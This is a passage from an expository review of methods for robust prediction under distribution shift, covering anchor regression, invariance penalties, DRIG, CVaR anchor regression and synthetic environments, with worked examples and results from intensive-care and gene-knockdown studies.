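In the glasses task, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compressed the photographs of people with glasses more strongly, a barely visible change. The standard network relied on compression so heavily that it misclassified more than half of the test images when the link between compression and glasses was reversed. The penalty more than halved that error, but raised the error on ordinary test images from 2% to 13%. At these error rates, the penalty lowers the overall error only if more than about 23% of future images come from the reversed distribution.

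The groups in this task were different photographs of the same person, which vary in many ways besides image quality. When each group contained two copies of one photograph at different compression levels, the error on the reversed set fell from 28% to 13%. Adding the copies to the training data without the penalty made almost no difference, because poor quality was still correlated with glasses in the extra images.

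The movement task used computer-drawn stick figures. In the training images, children tended to move a lot and adults tended to stand still, as might happen if many of the pictures of children came from playgrounds. Height is the core feature, since adults are taller than children in any setting. Fifty pairs among 20,000 images cut the error on the reversed set from 41% to 9%. With 20 pairs the results varied widely from run to run, and hundreds or thousands of pairs brought little further improvement.

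To tell men from women, they also tried features from Inception V3, a much larger network already trained on other images. The error on the reversed set was 30% without the penalty and 22% with it, so better features alone did not solve the problem. Grouping images only by label, ignoring who was in them, did not reduce the error on that set.

Which features count as style is partly a human decision. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether being gray is essential to being an elephant, using the example of Elmer, the patchwork elephant from the children's books. They trained a network to tell elephants from horses and paired 250 elephant photographs with grayscale copies. The standard network's error was 24% on ordinary photographs and 52% on photographs where the horses were gray and the elephants reddish brown. With the penalty, the error was about 30% on both sets.

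## Limits and tests, 2020 to 2026

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the true relation is linear and that the training data already contain the kinds of change that will occur later. Since 2020, several papers have shown what can still be guaranteed when one of these assumptions fails. Others report tests of the methods on data from many hospitals, regions and experiments.

### Curved relations and hidden confounders

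Christiansen and colleagues study the model Y = f(X) + ξ. The causal function f may be curved, and ξ combines the noise with the effects of the hidden variables H, which may also influence X. Interventions can change X but leave f, H and the noise alone. If an analyst predicts with a function g, the mean squared error under intervention i is

E_i[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E_i[ξ(f(X) − g(X))].

When g = f, only E[ξ²] remains, so f has the same error under every intervention. Another g can have a lower error only if the last term is negative, which can happen when g uses X to help predict the hidden variables.

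If an experimenter assigns X at random, X becomes independent of H, the last term is zero, and no g can have an error below E[ξ²]. Christiansen and colleagues call such an intervention confounding-removing. One such intervention in F is therefore enough to make the causal predictor optimal, even if f is nonlinear.

A shift intervention preserves the dependence between X and H, so X still helps predict H's effect on Y. This is why OLS beat the causal coefficient under small shifts in the worked example for anchor regression, where X = A + H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y. If a lottery assigns X in that example with mean 0 and variance v, X no longer carries information about H, and the OLS error is 5 + 0.44v, which is never below the causal coefficient's error of 5.

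When shifts are limited, then, the g that is optimal for F may differ from f. Christiansen and colleagues prove that this g does at least as well as f in the worst case if the actual interventions all belong to F. The error of f is the same everywhere, so if the largest error of g over F is no higher than that, its largest error over any part of F is no higher either. The guarantee does not cover interventions outside F.

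### What the training data leave open

All this assumes that the analyst can find f or g. In practice, several models may fit the training data equally well, and the analyst then needs one predictor that is close to optimal under all of them.

Christiansen and colleagues give an example in which no such predictor exists. Let H = sε_H, where s is an unknown positive number, and let

X = A + ε_X + H/s
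Y = βX + ε_Y + H/s.

The scale s cancels, so the training data are the same for every s. If an intervention sets X equal to H, then Y = (β + 1/s)X + ε_Y. The best coefficient is then β + 1/s, which the analyst can't know even if they know β exactly. Any coefficient other than β has an arbitrarily large error for some s.

A more ordinary problem is extrapolation. Suppose the wettest day in the training data had 50 mm of rain, and two functions agree up to 50 mm but differ by d at 80 mm. Both fit the data equally well. Any prediction for 80 mm will be at least d/2 away from one of them, and d can be any size. To rule this out, Christiansen and colleagues assume that the values of f within the training range determine its values everywhere, as they do for linear functions. Their method, NILE, allows f to curve inside the range and assumes that it continues as a straight line outside. They also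 prove that, for sufficiently flexible classes of functions, generalization beyond the training range is impossible without an assumption of this kind. Curvature is not a problem for interventions that stay inside the range, provided the training data identify f there.

Even linear models have a version of this problem. For example, training hospitals may differ in their patients' ages but use the same laboratory equipment. Their data then show how a predictor performs on older patients, but not how it performs with new equipment. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2024), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method can do in this situation. For each b, they compute the worst-case risk under every model that fits the training data and take the largest. The smallest such value over all b is the best guarantee any method can give.

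A small example with one predictor shows how this works. The training data come from a single environment, where X has variance 1, the OLS coefficient is 1 and the residual variance is 1. Because of hidden confounding, the causal coefficient β could be anything from 0 to 1. If X later shifts by t, the error of b is

(β − b)²t² + (1 − b)² + 1.

For t = 2, OLS has an error of 5 if β is 0. Choosing b = ½ guarantees an error of at most 2.25, and no other b can guarantee less. The data here contain no shift for anchor regression to use, so it gives the same estimate as OLS for every γ.

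Kostin and colleagues prove that existing robust methods are suboptimal when future shifts occur in directions not seen in training. In their experiments, the gap widened as the share of unseen directions grew. A method's ranking on a benchmark may therefore depend on how many of the test shifts already occurred in training.

### Changes in noise

Anchor regression can also miss changes that did occur in training. With the environment as the anchor, it compares only the average errors of the environments, so it ignores a change that leaves the averages alone. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb extended it to such changes with a method called Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG). Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, give its criterion as

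R₀(b) + γ Σₑ ωₑ(Rₑ(b) − R₀(b)),

where R₀ is the mean squared error in a reference environment, Rₑ is the error in environment e, and the weights ωₑ sum to 1. The reference environment has to be the least noisy one. In a linear model the criterion equals the worst-case risk over a class of perturbations that may change both means and variances, with γ setting their size.

The river example shows how DRIG differs from anchor regression. Suppose the gauge noise η has variance 1 in the reference environment and 4 in a second, with equal weights, and all means stay at zero. The average error is zero in both environments for every b, so anchor regression returns pooled OLS, (5/7, 2/7), for any γ. The excess error in the second environment is 3b₂², and DRIG gives b₂ = 1/(2 + 1.5γ) and b₁ = 1 − b₂. With γ = 10 the coefficients are about (0.94, 0.06), and they approach β = (1, 0) as γ grows.

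### Causal features against all features

Practitioners cannot learn from this theory how large real shifts are. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks using tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. For each task, they selected the features they judged to be causes of the target, then compared models trained on those features with models trained on all available features.

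Models trained on all the features were more accurate in every task, both in the training domain and in the new one. Accuracy did not fall less for models trained on only the causal features when the domain changed. Methods designed for domain generalization did no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

This result is evidence against routinely dropping non-causal features, but it does not contradict the theorem, because moving a model from one region to another is rarely an arbitrary intervention on its inputs. A forecaster who compared OLS with β on rivers whose gauges read only slightly too high would also find OLS more accurate. The researchers also sorted the features by judgment, and a missed cause would put the causal models at a disadvantage. But they report that their findings hold when some features are misclassified, so mild shifts seem the better explanation.

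### Nine intensive-care databases

Later work has mostly tested the compromise between OLS and causal prediction. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, first released in 2025 and accepted by a journal in 2026, is the largest application of anchor regression so far. It covers 400,000 patients in nine databases from the United States, Europe and China. The researchers, who include Bühlmann, had reason to expect little improvement, because earlier large studies had often found that methods designed for new domains did not beat simple baselines.

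They predicted four outcomes:

- the level of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead
- the level of lactate, a marker of poor circulation, 4 hours ahead
- acute kidney injury within 48 hours
- circulatory failure within 8 hours.

The researchers trained the models on six databases, leaving out the target when it was one of the six. They kept three more for testing only, because they expected these to differ most: a network of hospitals around Chicago, a children's hospital in Zhejiang and a hospital in Zigong whose patients all had suspected infections. They used the database as the anchor. Besides linear anchor regression, they tried a version with boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary version of either model.

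For creatinine, a γ above 1 lowered the boosted model's mean squared error by about 1% in four databases and by about 3% at the children's hospital. The linear model's error fell by about 1% to 3% in Salzburg, Zigong and the children's hospital, and by less in two American databases. The study reports no improvement with either model in Amsterdam or in the newer of two Boston databases. For kidney injury, the boosted model's score on a standard measure for rare events rose by about 1% in some databases and 4% at the children's hospital. Predictions of lactate and circulatory failure also improved in only some databases, often the three kept for testing.

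These gains are small, but the researchers argue that percentages understate them. They asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model. With the best γ, the outside data was worth roughly twice as many local patients in several databases. At the children's hospital, though, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the outside creatinine model, even with the anchor penalty. The percentage gain was largest there because the outside model was so poor to begin with.

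The gains also depend on choosing γ well. The researchers left out one training database at a time and kept the γ that gave the best predictions for it. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which suited the similar hospitals but was too small for the dissimilar ones, where a larger γ would have helped most. With the linear model, the best γ also fell about tenfold whenever the ordinary penalty on large coefficients increased tenfold, so γ could no longer be interpreted simply as the size of the expected shift.

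The data departed from the theory in other ways. Anchor regression's guarantee assumes the noise is the same everywhere, but some databases were much harder to predict than others, and these differences were far larger than the gains. The method still helped when the researchers used diagnosis codes as anchors, even though hospitals assign these codes at the end of a stay. The codes therefore partly result from the patient's condition, which the theory does not allow.

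The most practical result is that the best use of outside data depends on how many local patients a hospital has. With very few, the hospital does best with the outside model as it is. With more, it should refit that model to its own data, which for the linear model means minimizing the local error plus α‖b − b_out‖². The added term pulls the coefficients toward those learned elsewhere. With enough local patients, the hospital should ignore the outside data. For five of the six training databases, the outside data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For creatinine or lactate at the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients. A hospital that can collect a few hundred records may therefore gain more from them than from any choice of γ.

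### Three refinements from autumn 2026

Londschien, who also led the intensive-care study, addresses rare but very different environments in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026). Anchor regression averages its penalty over all environments, so a rare one has little effect unless γ is large. But a large γ also adds unnecessary protection against common shifts. Londschien instead averages only over the worst fraction α of the environments. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

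In his main example, 90% of the data come from environments that shift X₁ by 1 in either direction, and 10% from environments that shift X₂ by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both predictors, so anchor regression needs γ ≥ 10 to cover a squared shift of 9. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 is enough. Working out the errors shows that this costs nothing in the common environments:

| Method | Error in common environments | Error in rare environments |
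|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR version, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

If the shifts are Gaussian, the new method has no such advantage and its estimates vary more from sample to sample. Londschien also trained models on six million New York taxi fares from July 2019 and tested them on fares from April 2020, when the pandemic had left the city much emptier. Lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of pickup zones, while the average error stayed similar.

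Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, show that anchor regression can miss the causal coefficients however large γ becomes. With two environments and an indicator of the environment as the anchor, an infinite γ only forces the average error to be the same in both, which gives one equation for the two coefficients in their example. In the river example, suppose rainfall is 3 units higher on average in one environment and the gauge reads 1 unit too high on average in the other. Equal average errors then require 3b₁ + 2b₂ = 3, where b₁ is the coefficient on rainfall and b₂ the coefficient on the gauge reading. The causal coefficients (1, 0) satisfy this equation, but so do (0.75, 0.375), which fit the training data better because they give weight to the gauge.

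Their own method also compares the variances and covariances in the two environments, which gives one equation per predictor. In the example, its estimate approaches (1, 0). They then tested the method on human cells in which experimenters had suppressed single genes, a procedure called a knockdown. They predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others, under 417 knockdowns that had not occurred in training. With about 12,600 training cells, OLS was more accurate than their method for 75% of the knockdowns, usually by a small margin. With 200 training cells, that share fell to 23%.

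Yang and colleagues try to do without environments. If the noise in Y is independent of the causal prediction, the causal function has the same mean squared error for high and low predictions. Their method gives more weight to observations with high or low predictions, treats each reweighted data set as a synthetic environment, and penalizes prediction functions whose error differs between these environments. It can't work if all variables are jointly Gaussian, because OLS then also has the same error for high and low predictions. In the river example with Gaussian noise, the method would therefore keep the gauge.

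They used the same kind of knockdown data, with 50 test knockdowns. The table gives the largest mean squared error among the 50, averaged over 20 random selections of training data:

| Knockdowns in training | OLS | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | DRIG with synthetic environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
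| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

Synthetic environments help most when real ones are scarce, and with ten knockdowns DRIG does better without them. But Yang and colleagues chose every method's settings using the test errors, so the table shows the best each method could have done. They do not yet have a way to choose the strength of their penalty from the training data. They had also picked the 50 knockdowns on which OLS, fitted to untreated cells, did worst. Berarducci and colleagues tested a different robust method on all 417 of their unseen knockdowns, and OLS usually did better when it had plenty of data.
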